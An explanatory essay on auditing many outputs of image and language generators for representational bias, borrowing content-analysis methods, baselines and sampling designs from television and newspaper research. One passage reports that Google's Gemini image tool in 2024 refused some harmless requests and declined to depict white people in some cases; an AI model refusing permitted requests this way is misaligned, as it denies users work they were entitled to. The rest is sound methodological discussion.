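# Auditing sets of generated outputs with the methods of media content analysis

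## Why reviewing outputs one at a time misses patterns across many

A set-level audit is an evaluation of how features are distributed across many of a generative model's outputs. Suppose someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a nurse, and 98 of them show a woman. Each picture is acceptable on its own. The uniform looks right, the hands have five fingers, and nothing in it demeans anybody. A reviewer who passes or blocks the pictures one at a time will pass all 100, and the reviewer's log will record only those passes, not that 98 of the nurses were women.

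The numbers in that case are invented, but they are close to real ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Images Portraying Nurses Through the Decades*, Reed, Dodson and colleagues (2025) had three commercial generators each make 96 pictures of nurses in October 2024. Women made up 100% of the nurses from Midjourney, 97.9% of those from Google's ImageFX and 61.5% of those from Adobe Firefly. In the United States, about 10% of registered nurses are men. The real pictures were more objectionable than the invented ones, since the researchers judged 28.8% of them to be sexualized. A reviewer checking pictures one at a time against a rule on sexualized content could have caught those, but would not have learned the share of women.

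### What a string of passes can reveal

Per-item review checks each output alone and passes or blocks it. The verdict depends only on that output, not on how often the model produces others like it. Suppose model A draws women 98% of the time and model B 60% of the time, and every output either model can produce would pass. Both review logs will then contain only passes, so no calculation on the verdicts can distinguish the two models. Reviewing more outputs would only add more passes, and reviewing them more carefully would not help because the verdicts were already correct.

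Existing image generators differ in how often they depict a hospital chief executive as a man. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* reports that men appeared in all 100 pictures from DALL-E, 96 of 100 from Midjourney and 68 of 100 from Imagen. A single picture of a man in a suit in a hospital corridor is unobjectionable whichever model made it.

Assuming that everything passes is a strong assumption, since real reviewers do block some outputs. Their log then contains one frequency, the block rate, and two models can differ on it. But the block rate only measures how often outputs break the rules, and it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would make it track the share of nurses drawn as women. A rule against pictures of women nurses would remove the skew by blocking every such picture. Blocking a random fraction of them could work in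 principle, but to set the fraction, somebody must first know how often the model draws women, which per-item review doesn't measure. A rule such as "block this picture if the last nine all showed women" is no longer per-item review, because it depends on other pictures.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harms, where a single output is harmful by itself, as a slur is, from distributional harms, where outputs are harmful in aggregate. Its example of the second kind is the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context leaves gender open may do harm over many uses. The two kinds also need different measures. For slurs, the aim is to reduce their number, while a distributional measure usually compares some quantity between groups.

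Reviewing outputs one at a time is especially likely to miss omissions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a system that writes fantasy stories and makes all its villains male. A male villain isn't a defect in any single story, so a reviewer can notice the lack of female villains only by looking across many stories.

Some evidence suggests that even good rules for single outputs will not also correct the distribution across many. DeepMind trained its dialogue agent Sparrow to follow a list of specific rules, including one against stereotypes. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) points out that an agent that obeys this rule will not tell anyone that women make bad scientists, but may still rarely mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists. The same paper cites earlier work in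 which measures against harms in single outputs, such as toxicity, made distributional harms worse.

A filter that checks outputs one at a time can skew a set even if every output it passes is fine. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model writes 1,000 stories, 200 of them with a disabled main character, and that a filter wrongly blocks 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800. That leaves 140 such stories out of 900, so their share falls from 20% to under 16%. Such a filter is plausible because *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several audits in which moderation systems were more likely to flag identity-related content by mistake. It also notes that AI companies rely heavily on automated moderation because their products show content as soon as it is generated, and that no human moderator is involved at that point. So automated review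 of individual outputs is the main check that most outputs get.

Simulated psychiatric patients show this gap clearly because each response can be checked against a diagnostic rule and the whole set against population data. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four language models answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients. Each model received 120 demographic profiles, with the request worded two ways, and answered each combination 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses. The diagnostic rule requires a depressed patient to report low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients with elevated scores satisfied it. The simulated populations, however, did not match real ones. On a depression scale from 0 to 24, every group that Keough could compare with US health survey data scored between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high, and 18.2% of the simulated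 patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

The group-by-group figures are the more reliable part of these results. Keough's grid gave every combination of traits equal weight, which no real population does, and half of its personas were transgender. The comparisons by group leave those personas out, which corrects for the largest distortion, and the errors are large enough to remain. A clinician reading the cases one at a time would have had little reason to object to any of them.

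AI evaluators do examine aggregates. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues sorted, only four dealt with instance harms. But most of the 17 used short texts, often single sentences that practitioners or crowd workers had written for the test. Media researchers, by contrast, have long described whole pictures, scripts and videos, recording many features at once in a way that a second team could repeat.

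### Coding instead of judging

Reed and colleagues use content analysis, which means systematically and replicably coding messages into categories by written rules, then analyzing the results statistically. They quote the methodologist Kimberly Neuendorf, who defines it as "a summarizing quantitative analysis of messages that relies on the scientific method". The written rules make up the codebook, which specifies which units to code, which variables to record and how to make coding decisions. A coder is the person or model that applies the codebook, and a model in that role is called an automated coder.

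A coder looks at one picture at a time, as a reviewer does, but records what the picture shows instead of a verdict on it. For one of the nurse pictures, the coder records that the nurse is female, has light skin, looks serious, wears a white cap and has no name badge, without judging whether any of this is acceptable. Reed and colleagues recorded 12 such variables for each of their 288 pictures. Someone has to add up these records to find that 66.3% of the nurses wear a hat or cap and 13.8% wear a name badge.

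Such a table can show two kinds of skew. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026), who published a codebook for AI-generated images, define representational bias as the systematic over- or underrepresentation of social groups, and presentational bias as skew in how groups are portrayed, with stereotypes as the main concern. The 98 women among 100 nurses are a case of representational bias if the right comparison would give fewer women. If the women smiled and the men did not, that would be presentational bias.

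Per-item review can sometimes catch presentational bias, since a demeaning portrayal is visible in a single output. In the codebook by Döring and colleagues, coders record whether a depicted woman appears sexualized, smiles, has long hair, and wears a dress or skirt. A reviewer might well block a picture because the woman appears sexualized, but nobody would block one for a smile or a skirt. Yet a generator that gives nearly every woman both is repeating a stereotype. Most presentational bias therefore needs to be counted across many outputs too.

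Researchers have already applied content analysis to generated images. In health communication alone, Döring and Shevtsova found twenty studies in which people coded AI images by hand. In one of the larger recent studies, *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two anesthesiologists each assessed 4,400 images of anesthesia, pain and intensive care staff. On average, men made up 68.5% of the people shown, and up to 90% of those in leadership roles.

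### Television drama and advertisements

The idea of studying a medium's whole output rather than its worst items owes much to George Gerbner of the University of Pennsylvania. His Cultural Indicators project began in 1967 with a study for a US national commission on the causes and prevention of violence. It soon widened to cover what picture of the world American television gave its viewers, and whether those who watched most came to believe it. In Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), Gerbner and four co-authors describe the project's three lines of work: studying the policies behind the flow of programs, coding the programs themselves (message system analysis), and surveying viewers (cultivation analysis).

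Message system analysis is the precursor of the set-level audit. Each year, Gerbner and colleagues recorded a sample of network drama, and coders noted who appeared, in what role, and who hurt whom. *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality* (1980) reports that the archive covered 1,674 programs and 4,785 major characters by 1979. It explains that the team wanted to study what "large communities absorb over long periods of time", not to analyze specific programs or judge artistic merit.

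The Violence Index added together the percentage of programs with any violence, the rates of violent episodes per program and per hour (each counted double), and the percentages of characters involved in violence and in killing. The team calculated it for networks, time slots and genres, and deliberately not for the individual programs in a year's sample. For each type of character, they also compared the number of victims with the number who committed violence. Women were much more likely than men to be victims, and only two types, old men and "bad" women, hurt others more often than others hurt them. A network censor reading scripts would have had no grounds to stop a detective story because a woman is murdered in it, since the pattern appears only across hundreds of characters. The project's plainest result also required counting across many programs. In prime time, men outnumbered women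 by three to one, according to museum.tv's *Audience Research*.

Similar studies of advertisements began in the early 1970s. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Window Dressing on the Set* (1977), members of the National Organization for Women monitored 1,241 commercials on a New York station in 1972 and concluded that women appeared in them either as sex objects or as homemakers and mothers. An advertising industry board largely agreed in 1975, finding that women seldom appeared in paid work and that those who did were mostly secretaries and stewardesses.

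The report also describes complaints that a single advertisement could provoke. In 1971 National Airlines ran advertisements in which a young stewardess gave her first name and invited the viewer to "Fly Me". Anyone could object to that after seeing it once, and many people did. Nobody could object in the same way to one commercial with a housewife in it. The objection had to be that so many commercials showed women as housewives and so few showed them in other roles, and somebody had to count the roles across many commercials to show this.

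NOW was a campaigning organization with a stake in the answer. A count like this persuades a sceptic only if other people following the same rules would get roughly the same numbers, and much of the technique of content analysis is meant to ensure that they do. By 1977 the Commission had based its own findings about the portrayal of women and minorities mainly on two content analyses, one of television drama from 1969 to 1974 and one of a week of network news.

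### When the source is a model

Coders work in much the same way whether a studio or a model made the picture or script. The differences come earlier, when the researcher decides what to study.

A broadcast schedule is finite, so a researcher in 1975 could have listed every drama that the three networks aired that season, recorded some of them and argued with colleagues about whether the selection was typical. No such list exists for a generative model, because people can write prompts without limit and a single prompt can yield a new output each time. With the default settings that Keough used, a third of the simulated patients moved to a different severity category between two runs of the same prompt. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes the general point that repeated generation yields a distribution over the people depicted, in which some kinds of people recur and others never appear.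 The auditor wants to know that distribution but has only a sample from it, produced by the auditor's own requests.

The sample also depends on the auditor's prompts. A television program is the same whoever records it, whereas *Position* (2026) shows the same model receiving opposite fairness verdicts under different evaluation protocols, depending on the evaluator's choice of prompts. The nurse study has a mild form of this problem. Ten of its twelve prompts asked for a nurse from a particular decade between the 1920s and the 2010s, and a woman in a white cap is a reasonable answer for the earlier decades. The 100% for Midjourney therefore applies to those twelve prompts and may not hold for someone who types "nurse" today. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. In the hospital study, DALL-E drew 100 men out of 100 for the chief executive and 46 out of 100 for the chief nursing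 officer.

Gerbner's case for studying aggregates relied heavily on nearly everybody being exposed to the same patterns. In 1975 American households had the television on for almost seven hours a day, and a heavy viewer could at least have come to suspect a pattern. A generated picture mostly goes only to the person who requested it, although some travel further, in advertisements or teaching material for example. When 100 users each ask for a nurse, each usually sees one picture, and none of them can tell that 98 got a woman. Set-level audits are therefore more necessary than they were for broadcasting, since only the company that holds the logs has the whole set. A skewed distribution is also weaker evidence of an effect on people, because Gerbner's premise of shared exposure can no longer be assumed.

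Model auditors have one advantage over television researchers, who could only study what the networks aired. An auditor can generate more outputs, repeat a request 30 times, or change one word of it and keep the rest fixed.

In the storyboard example, an invented audit, a model writes storyboards for household product advertisements. The auditor gives it 80 prompts and collects five storyboards for each, 400 in all. A storyboard that shows a woman wiping down a worktop while a man explains the spray would pass review on its own, but the auditor wants to know how many of the 400 look like that.

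## Deciding which pattern would be a harm and what to compare it with

Suppose the auditor in the invented storyboard example finds a woman cleaning in 240 of the 400 storyboards. Somebody at the company can reply that women do more of the housework in real life, that a man cleans in 200 of the storyboards, or that commercials made by people are worse. Each reply compares the count with a different number. If the auditor has not chosen that number in advance, they will have to argue about it after the results are in, when everybody knows which choice suits them.

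### From a worry to a claim

An auditor can measure a worry like "the model is sexist about housework" only after specifying which outputs it concerns, which group, which feature, what to compare with, and how large a gap would matter. For the storyboards, the claim might be that when the prompt leaves the characters' gender open, the share of women shown doing housework exceeds the share of men shown doing it by more than 10 percentage points. Stating the claim this specifically makes it possible to find out that it is false.

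Audits most often leave out how large a gap would be acceptable. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes target fairness, where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance from it, from threshold fairness, where they also state how much distance they would accept. Most of the research it reviews sets no threshold. One audit it cites did, and found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. Without a threshold, critics can call any gap a scandal, and companies can dismiss it as small.

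An auditor also needs a reason to call a skew a harm, since some skews, such as too many blue kettles in generated kitchens, are harmless. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) separates allocational harms, which deprive people of things like jobs or loans, from representational harms, which affect what people believe about a group and therefore the group's standing. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines representational harm by an output's effect, which is to help entrench a harmful social hierarchy. On either account, the auditor cannot observe the harm itself by coding outputs. Coding can only establish a pattern that would plausibly have that effect on the people who see it, and the auditor should explain why it would.

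### Absence, confinement, demeaning portrayal and sameness

*Absence* means that a group's share of the depicted people falls well below the comparison standard. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had five language models from 2023 write 500,000 short texts from 100 prompts that mentioned no race or gender. The models are long out of date, but the measures are still useful. The representation ratio divides a group's share of the characters by its share of the US population, so a value below 1 means the group is underrepresented. In stories about characters of equal standing, the median ratio for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, while the ratio for White characters was 1.25 or more. These figures are approximate because the team inferred race from first names.

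*Confinement* means that the group appears, but mostly in certain roles, so counting appearances alone could miss it. Half of the prompts asked for an unequal pair, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Shieh and colleagues computed a subordination ratio, which divides a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones. In the school stories, the struggling student was named Maria 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. For Sarah, the counts were 5,939 and 10,925.

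*Demeaning portrayal* means that outputs show members of a group as lower in status or less worthy of respect more often than they show other people this way. In the storyboards, the auditor could record, separately for women and men, how often another character corrects or laughs at the person cleaning.

*Sameness* means that the members of a group resemble each other more than real people do, or more than the members of other groups do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the later stages of training can reduce a group to a one-dimensional portrayal, and calls this especially harmful to groups with a history of such treatment. In an audit, sameness would appear as a narrow spread of ages, jobs, clothes or temperaments among, say, the older women in the set.

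A model can also portray everyone in a role the same way. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected over 1.5 million invented worker profiles from four language models across 41 US occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. An overall average can hide this, since a model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman may still depict 50% women.

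Fixing one of these patterns doesn't fix the others. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for biographies and personas in 63 occupations without specifying gender. Women outnumbered men on average, but the words that distinguished the women's texts from the men's were still stereotyped, so having more women in the outputs also meant repeating the stereotypes more often. From GPT-3.5 to the later GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions of women written without a specified gender became more similar, on average, to those the model wrote when asked for a woman.

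### Why one harm may need several measures

Different measures of the same pattern can disagree widely, as a study of image captioning, in which software writes one sentence about a photograph, shows. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) covers five types of harm: denying people the chance to identify themselves, presenting social groups as natural facts, stereotyping, erasing and demeaning. It proposes several measures for each type, including four for demeaning, and tries them on captions that the VinVL system wrote for 17,360 photographs.

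A search for words on a list of demeaning terms found none when it counted only each word's most common meaning, and 977 when it counted any of the word's meanings. A search for particular insults with a known history, such as calling Black men boys or grown women girls, found 27 captions. None used "female" as a noun for a woman. The remaining measure was how often captions failed to mention a person in the picture, which differed by 1.1 percentage points between people with darker and lighter skin, with a margin of error of 1.6.

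An auditor with only the word list would have reported no problem, because "girl" is an ordinary word and whether it demeans depends on who is in the photograph.

One measure of stereotyping counted captions with a word that the picture did not support, because the system may have drawn that word from a stereotype. It flagged 65% of the captions. Wang and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because it included harmless cases such as "street" where the human label was "road". Another measure covered only objects that captions mentioned correctly. After adjustment for the objects' size and position, it showed that captions mentioned ties less often when the person was a woman. This measure is much narrower and cannot detect an object that the system made up.

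For the storyboards, the auditor might measure demeaning portrayal by insulting words, by who gets corrected and by who never speaks. The auditor should decide beforehand which of these measures to treat as an upper limit and which to take at face value.

### Five things to compare with

If 40 of 100 pictures of people in some job show women, the share of women is 10 percentage points too low compared with an equal split, but 10 points too high compared with a workforce that is 30% women. Two auditors who use these different baselines can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both have coded every picture correctly.

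An equal-shares standard needs no outside data, so nobody can accuse the auditor of picking a convenient source, and it doesn't build in today's inequalities. But it depends on the list of categories. An equal share is 25% with four racial groups and about 14% with seven, and splitting one group in two lowers the target for the others. Equal shares are also the wrong expectation for many prompts.

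Population and workforce figures give the audit an external baseline and suit outputs that people will take as information, but the result can depend on which figures are chosen. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared eight image models with world population figures, under which White people are about 11% of humanity, and found that three models drew White faces more than 80% of the time. In the US figures that Shieh and colleagues used, the White share is 59%. Those three models draw too many White faces on either basis, but a model that drew them 40% of the time would be far above the world figure and well below the US one.

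The choice of country can matter for gender as well. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, used English and German prompts to generate 21,140 pictures of people in 151 occupations with five image models. An earlier study had found image models more biased than US labor statistics. Klassert and colleagues compared their results with German employment figures from 2024 and found no such excess. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models showed less male skew than the German workforce. But women were only 34% of the faces in that category for German prompts and 26% for English ones, so the same pictures skew heavily male when compared with equal shares.

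The contrast between the two countries is weaker evidence than the contrast with equal shares, because the earlier study used different models and prompts as well as different statistics. A cleaner test would compare the same set of pictures with both countries' statistics. Klassert and colleagues also could only approximately match their occupations to the official sectors. Some of their German prompts used the feminine form of the job title, which explicitly specifies a woman. If those pictures were included in the comparison, they made the models seem less inclined to depict men than they are.

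Official categories can also limit or skew the comparison. Van der Linden and colleagues could not check nonbinary people or combinations such as Black women, because the US table they used doesn't report them. They found that the share of White workers in the generated profiles was on average 31 percentage points below the official share, but some of that gap probably comes from differences in how workers are categorized. The US figures can count one worker as both White and Hispanic, whereas fewer than 1% of the generated profiles had more than one label. A cook whom the model labels only "Hispanic" is not counted as White, but the official table may well count a similar worker as both.

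Existing media are the natural standard when generated material replaces them. If the storyboards will replace scripts by human copywriters, the company may reasonably want to know whether the model does worse than the copywriters did. The auditor should have the same coders apply the same codebook to both, since older published counts used other rules. This comparison can't show that the result is acceptable, because a model that matched the prime-time drama of Gerbner's day would have three men for every woman.

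Comparing a model with another model, or with last year's version, takes little work and is exact, because the prompts and the codebook are identical and nobody has to agree on an ideal. It may be all that a buyer choosing between two products needs. But models often share a skew. All four of the language models that van der Linden and colleagues tested made most chefs women, though women are 23% of American chefs, and all four greatly exaggerated the share of housekeepers who are Hispanic. These models would have looked normal if they had been compared only with each other.

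Finally, the auditor can compare groups within the set, as the subordination ratio does. The storyboard claim about women and men doing housework rests on this kind of comparison, which needs no outside table. However, the comparison cannot show that a group is missing, and it fails when a group hardly appears. Shieh and colleagues had to leave Pacific Islander and Native American names out of part of their analysis because the models almost never produced names distinctive of those groups.

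Equality within the set isn't always reassuring either. Three of the four models in the occupation study typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. In official figures for the occupations compared, men earned a median of $7,592 more than women. An auditor who compared salaries only within the set would find no bias and miss that the models had left out a real pay gap.

### The largest gap among overlapping groups

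All of this gets harder when groups overlap. Suppose half of the 100 pictures show women and half show men, but every woman is young and every man is old. The set is balanced by gender and by age, yet it contains no old women.

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, offer a score for such cases. They write it as

MPR(C, G, R) = sup over c in C of | E_G[c(X)] − E_R[c(X)] |

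Here X is a list of a depicted person's attributes, G is the distribution of pictures the model generates for a prompt, and R is the reference distribution. Each c is a function that turns the attributes into a number, and C is the set of functions the auditor allows. The auditor averages each c over the generated pictures (E_G) and over the reference (E_R), then takes the difference. "Sup" picks the largest difference, so the score is the worst gap on any group that C can describe.

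If c is 1 for a woman and 0 for anybody else, the score for the 40 women in 100 pictures is |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.10 against equal shares and |0.40 − 0.30| = 0.10 against the 30% workforce. Women are underrepresented in the first comparison and overrepresented in the second, but the absolute value discards that difference. An auditor who reports the score should therefore also report which group was over- or underrepresented.

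The functions in C determine whether the score accounts for overlapping groups, such as old women. In the set without old women, functions that look only at gender or only at age give a gap of 0. Adding a function that gives 1 for old women and 0 for everyone else raises the score to 0.25, because its average is 0 in the pictures and 0.25 in a balanced reference. Jung and colleagues mostly use decision trees, which divide people using a few yes-or-no questions about their attributes. The number of questions (the depth) limits how finely the score can divide people.

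The limit is necessary because 27 attributes already make more than 7 billion combinations, and measuring them all would take billions of pictures. Allowing more functions can only raise the score, and in a small sample some of the rise is noise. Scores from different collections are not comparable.

The finer division reveals what simpler counts miss. FairDiffusion, a method that steers an image generator toward gender balance, cut the score for gender from 1.18 to 0.27 across several occupations, but the score with age and race included fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

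The formula doesn't specify R, and Jung and colleagues call choosing it a main challenge. They usually use a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age. But they argue that a model shouldn't be penalized for drawing only men as players at the 2022 World Cup, which was a men's tournament, and that R should depend on the prompt in such cases.

They tested this with a request for a programmer of the ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose six programmers were women. The original model scored 0.40 against equal shares and 0.69 against the top 100 results of a Google image search. FairDiffusion scored 0.03 and 0.32, so it nearly matched equal shares but was still well off the search results. The search results were meant to represent an all-women history, but they can't have been coded as all women, because a nearly balanced model would then have scored about 0.5 or higher. Using search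 results in place of the historical record builds the search engine's own mix into the reference.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google's Gemini app is a public example of the problem of matching a standard to a prompt. Google added a feature for generating pictures of people in February 2024 and turned it off about three weeks later. According to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), the app had shown women or people of color in pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and had in some cases declined to depict white people.

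Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts that named a particular kind of person or a historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

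On this account, Google applied to all prompts an adjustment that suited only one class of them. An auditor who scored every prompt against equal shares would make the same mistake, and would have counted racially mixed German soldiers of 1943 as an improvement. The auditor therefore has to sort the prompts before choosing a standard, and set apart those where the wording or the history determines who should appear.

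Users could see this fault in a single picture, unlike the skew among the generated nurses, and they reported it. A company that relies on complaints will hear about such errors much sooner than about the skew that Google had been trying to correct.

Conservative critics accused Google of bias against white people. In a letter to the company, the office of Senator Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked whether it would commit to putting "factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" in training its models. Semafor's reporter thought that nobody at Google had wanted such pictures and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong. Raghavan's account supports the reporter's view of the cause but leaves the senator's question open. Even if the tuning had worked perfectly, people could still disagree about whether generated pictures of engineers should reflect the actual makeup of the profession.

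### Mirroring the world or correcting it

The case for mirroring is that people learn from pictures and stories, and what they learn should be true. A design team that asks a model for typical users of its product needs an accurate picture of them. Van der Linden and colleagues also warn of "diversity washing", in which images signal an inclusiveness that the real workplace lacks. If every generated boardroom is half women, people can more easily forget that real boardrooms have fewer.

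However, the real figures partly result from past exclusion, and a model that repeats them many times a day helps to make them look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues use workforce data throughout, but call it a descriptive baseline, not an ideal. They cite research finding that people who did not see themselves represented in an occupation were less likely to imagine entering it, and that role models who broke the stereotype raised motivation. Advertisements and children's books also don't need to match the census.

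Both sides rely on the same evidence. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what people believed about the real make-up of groups. If images have this effect, an inaccurate distribution misinforms people, but an accurate one passes the inequality on. I doubt that more data will settle this, and it seems better to choose the target according to the use, with workforce or population figures where people will take the output as a description of the world and something closer to equal shares where they won't. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which presents a system for steering image generators toward a distribution that the user chooses, argues that any target is a value judgment and should be declared so that others can inspect it.

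Many audit findings don't depend on which standard is chosen. In the job example, the verdict does depend on the standard, because 40% lies between the workforce figure and equal shares. But in the occupation study, a later Gemini language model made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce, which is too many by either standard. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar overshoot in stories by ten language models. In 35 of 106 occupations, at least 80% of the stories had female characters, while only five occupations had that share of male characters. According to the paper, this may challenge old stereotypes but may also create new ones.

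## Choosing which prompts, products and dates to sample

The auditor in the invented storyboard example now has a claim and a comparison standard, and needs storyboards to test the claim. The choice of requests can decide the result. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being" and in 27.5% of its pictures of "someone". The rate at which the model draws men is undefined until somebody specifies the requests, the product that receives them and the dates.

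### What a sample entitles the auditor to conclude

The content analysis textbook *Analyzing Media Messages* (Riffe, Lacy and Fico, 2005) distinguishes the population, which is everything the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, from the sampling frame, which is the list the researcher samples from. For the storyboards, the population might be every request that customers will send this year. The auditor can't list those requests, so the audit has to use a prompt frame, meaning the list or source that supplies its prompts, and its conclusions apply only to what that frame covers.

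In a probability sample, units are selected at random and every unit on the frame has a known chance of selection, so a researcher can calculate how far the sample's percentage is likely to be from the true one. If the company has 6,000 storyboard requests on file and the auditor picks 80 with a random number generator, the auditor can estimate, with a margin of error, what the model does with all 6,000.

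A purposive sample contains units that the researcher picked for a reason, such as 80 prompts written to cover the products where stereotypes seem most likely. A convenience sample contains whatever units were at hand, such as 80 prompts left over from a sales demonstration. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that estimating a sampling error for either kind of sample makes no sense and that significance tests on them are of dubious value. Media researchers use them anyway. The textbook cites a count of content analyses in one leading journal from 1971 to 1995, in which 68.1% used purposive samples and 9.7% used convenience samples.

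Many studies mix types of sampling. In the textbook's example, a researcher used ten Pennsylvania television stations because he could get them, but drew 95 newscasts at random from the 420 that they aired in about three weeks of 1976. He could generalize to all 420 newscasts, but not to other stations or other weeks. An auditor who sends 80 handwritten prompts five times each faces much the same limit. The model's outputs vary randomly for each prompt, so a margin of error can cover what would happen if somebody sent the same 80 prompts again, but not what would happen with other prompts, however many outputs the auditor collects.

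An auditor can still use a purposive sample to show that a skew exists for a stated kind of request, or to compare two models on the same prompts. But the sample can't show how common the skew is across all customer requests.

### One week a year, or seven scattered days

Gerbner's team recorded one week of network drama a year, usually in the fall. When something other than drama displaced a series that week, they taped another episode of the same series. Researchers at the UCLA Center for Communication Policy distrusted samples of one or two weeks because those weeks might be unusual, so they examined every series on broadcast television (*UCLA Television Violence Report*).

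Gerbner and colleagues tested their one-week fall samples several times. In one test, they drew 365 programs, one at random for each day of a year, and found no significant difference from the one-week samples in the mix of networks, formats, program types and comic or serious tone. They also coded a spring week in 1975 and another in 1976, and found few differences from the fall in the violence measures. Failing to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that two samples agree closely, but the result is plausible. A week of network drama includes almost every series then on the air, so another week would include mostly the same ones.

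Newspapers don't repeat themselves in this way, and researchers who study them often use a constructed week. They pick one Monday at random from all the Mondays in the period, then one Tuesday in the same way, and so on up to Sunday. *The Effectiveness of Random, Consecutive Day and Constructed Week Sampling* (Riffe, Aust and Lacy, 1993) compared this method with simple random and consecutive-day sampling, using a newspaper with a circulation of about 39,000. Coders had already counted the local stories in all 182 daily issues from six months of 1988, so the researchers knew the true average was 15.2 a day. They drew 20 samples of each type at each of four sizes, from 7 to 28 days, and checked how close the sample averages came to the true one. The standard error in the table is the typical distance between the two.

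| Type of sample | Gap between highest and lowest of 20 seven-day averages | Seven-day averages within two standard errors | Averages within one standard error, all four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed week | 3.8 stories | 100% | 85–90% |
| Simple random days | 7.8 stories | 95% | 55–75% |
| Consecutive days | 8.3 stories | 85% | 35–65% |

The constructed week did best because the number of local stories varies so much by day of the week. Sunday's paper averaged 24.8 and Saturday's 9.8. About a third of random seven-day samples from this period contain no Sunday, and others contain two or three. Seven consecutive days always include one Sunday, so they must have done poorly for another reason, presumably because papers from neighboring days cover the same local events.

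Riffe and colleagues concluded that one constructed week was enough for six months of the one newspaper they tested, and suggested two for a year. They tested only one variable, and the number does not carry over to other media. *The Efficiency of Constructed Week Sampling for Content Analysis of Online News* (2007) also found constructed weeks more efficient than the alternatives, but between two and five were necessary for the news aggregator it examined. For a study of newspapers in 2004, the Pew Research Center used 28 random days, four for each day of the week.

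The National Television Violence Study of the 1990s sampled programs in a similar way. Its researchers drew programs at random over many weeks and combined them into a composite week for each channel, so that no single week's events could dominate. *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (Education Week, 1998) reports that the last of the study's three annual reports covered 2,750 shows on network, independent, public, basic cable and premium cable channels, and found violence in six out of ten. The article contrasts this with a study paid for by the broadcast networks, which found that violent programming on network television had steadily declined. The cable industry's association had paid for the larger study. Both findings could be true, since violence can decline on the networks while most shows across all channels still contain some.

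Types of request can differ as much as a newspaper's editions do across the days of the week, so the auditor can treat them as strata, or groups that are sampled separately. In the storyboard example, the auditor might sort the 6,000 requests into eight product types, such as laundry detergent, floor cleaner and drain cleaner, and draw ten at random from each. A simple random sample of 80 could easily include 30 requests for detergent and one for drain cleaner. Drawing ten from each type will overrepresent the rare types, so the auditor has to weight the results before reporting an overall figure.

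Sorting helps only if the types differ in the feature the auditor is measuring. The textbook reports that stratifying by month or season helped much less with weekly newspapers, whose content follows weaker cycles. It also warns against taking every nth item from a list that follows a regular cycle. Taking every fourth issue of a monthly magazine selects the same three months each year, and taking every tenth request from a log can select the same product each time if one customer's software sends requests in batches of ten.

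### Thirteen countries in one week of May

In *Gender-Role Portrayals in Television Advertising Across the Globe*, Matthes, Prieler and Adam (2016) had to make most of the sampling decisions that an auditor of a model faces. They asked whether advertisements stereotype women and men less in countries with more gender equality. Most earlier studies had covered a single country, so two studies' results could have differed because of their dates, sampling or codebooks rather than their countries.

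In May 2014 the team recorded 15 hours of prime time per channel in 13 countries in Asia, Europe and the Americas, from 6 to 11 p.m. on the Wednesday, Friday and Sunday of one week. They generally chose the private channel with the largest audience, because rules for public broadcasters differ between countries. In China they recorded the dominant state channel, and in Austria both a public and a private channel. In most countries recording began after Mother's Day, so that the holiday's advertisements would not distort the sample.

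They removed repeat airings, political advertisements, public service announcements, advertisements for films and CDs, and any dominated by a child, an animal or a cartoon figure. They also stopped collecting in a country once they had 150 advertisements. The paper gives a total of 1,755, but its counts by channel add up to 1,879. The difference of 124 equals the number from the private Austrian channel, although the Austrian results appear to include that channel.

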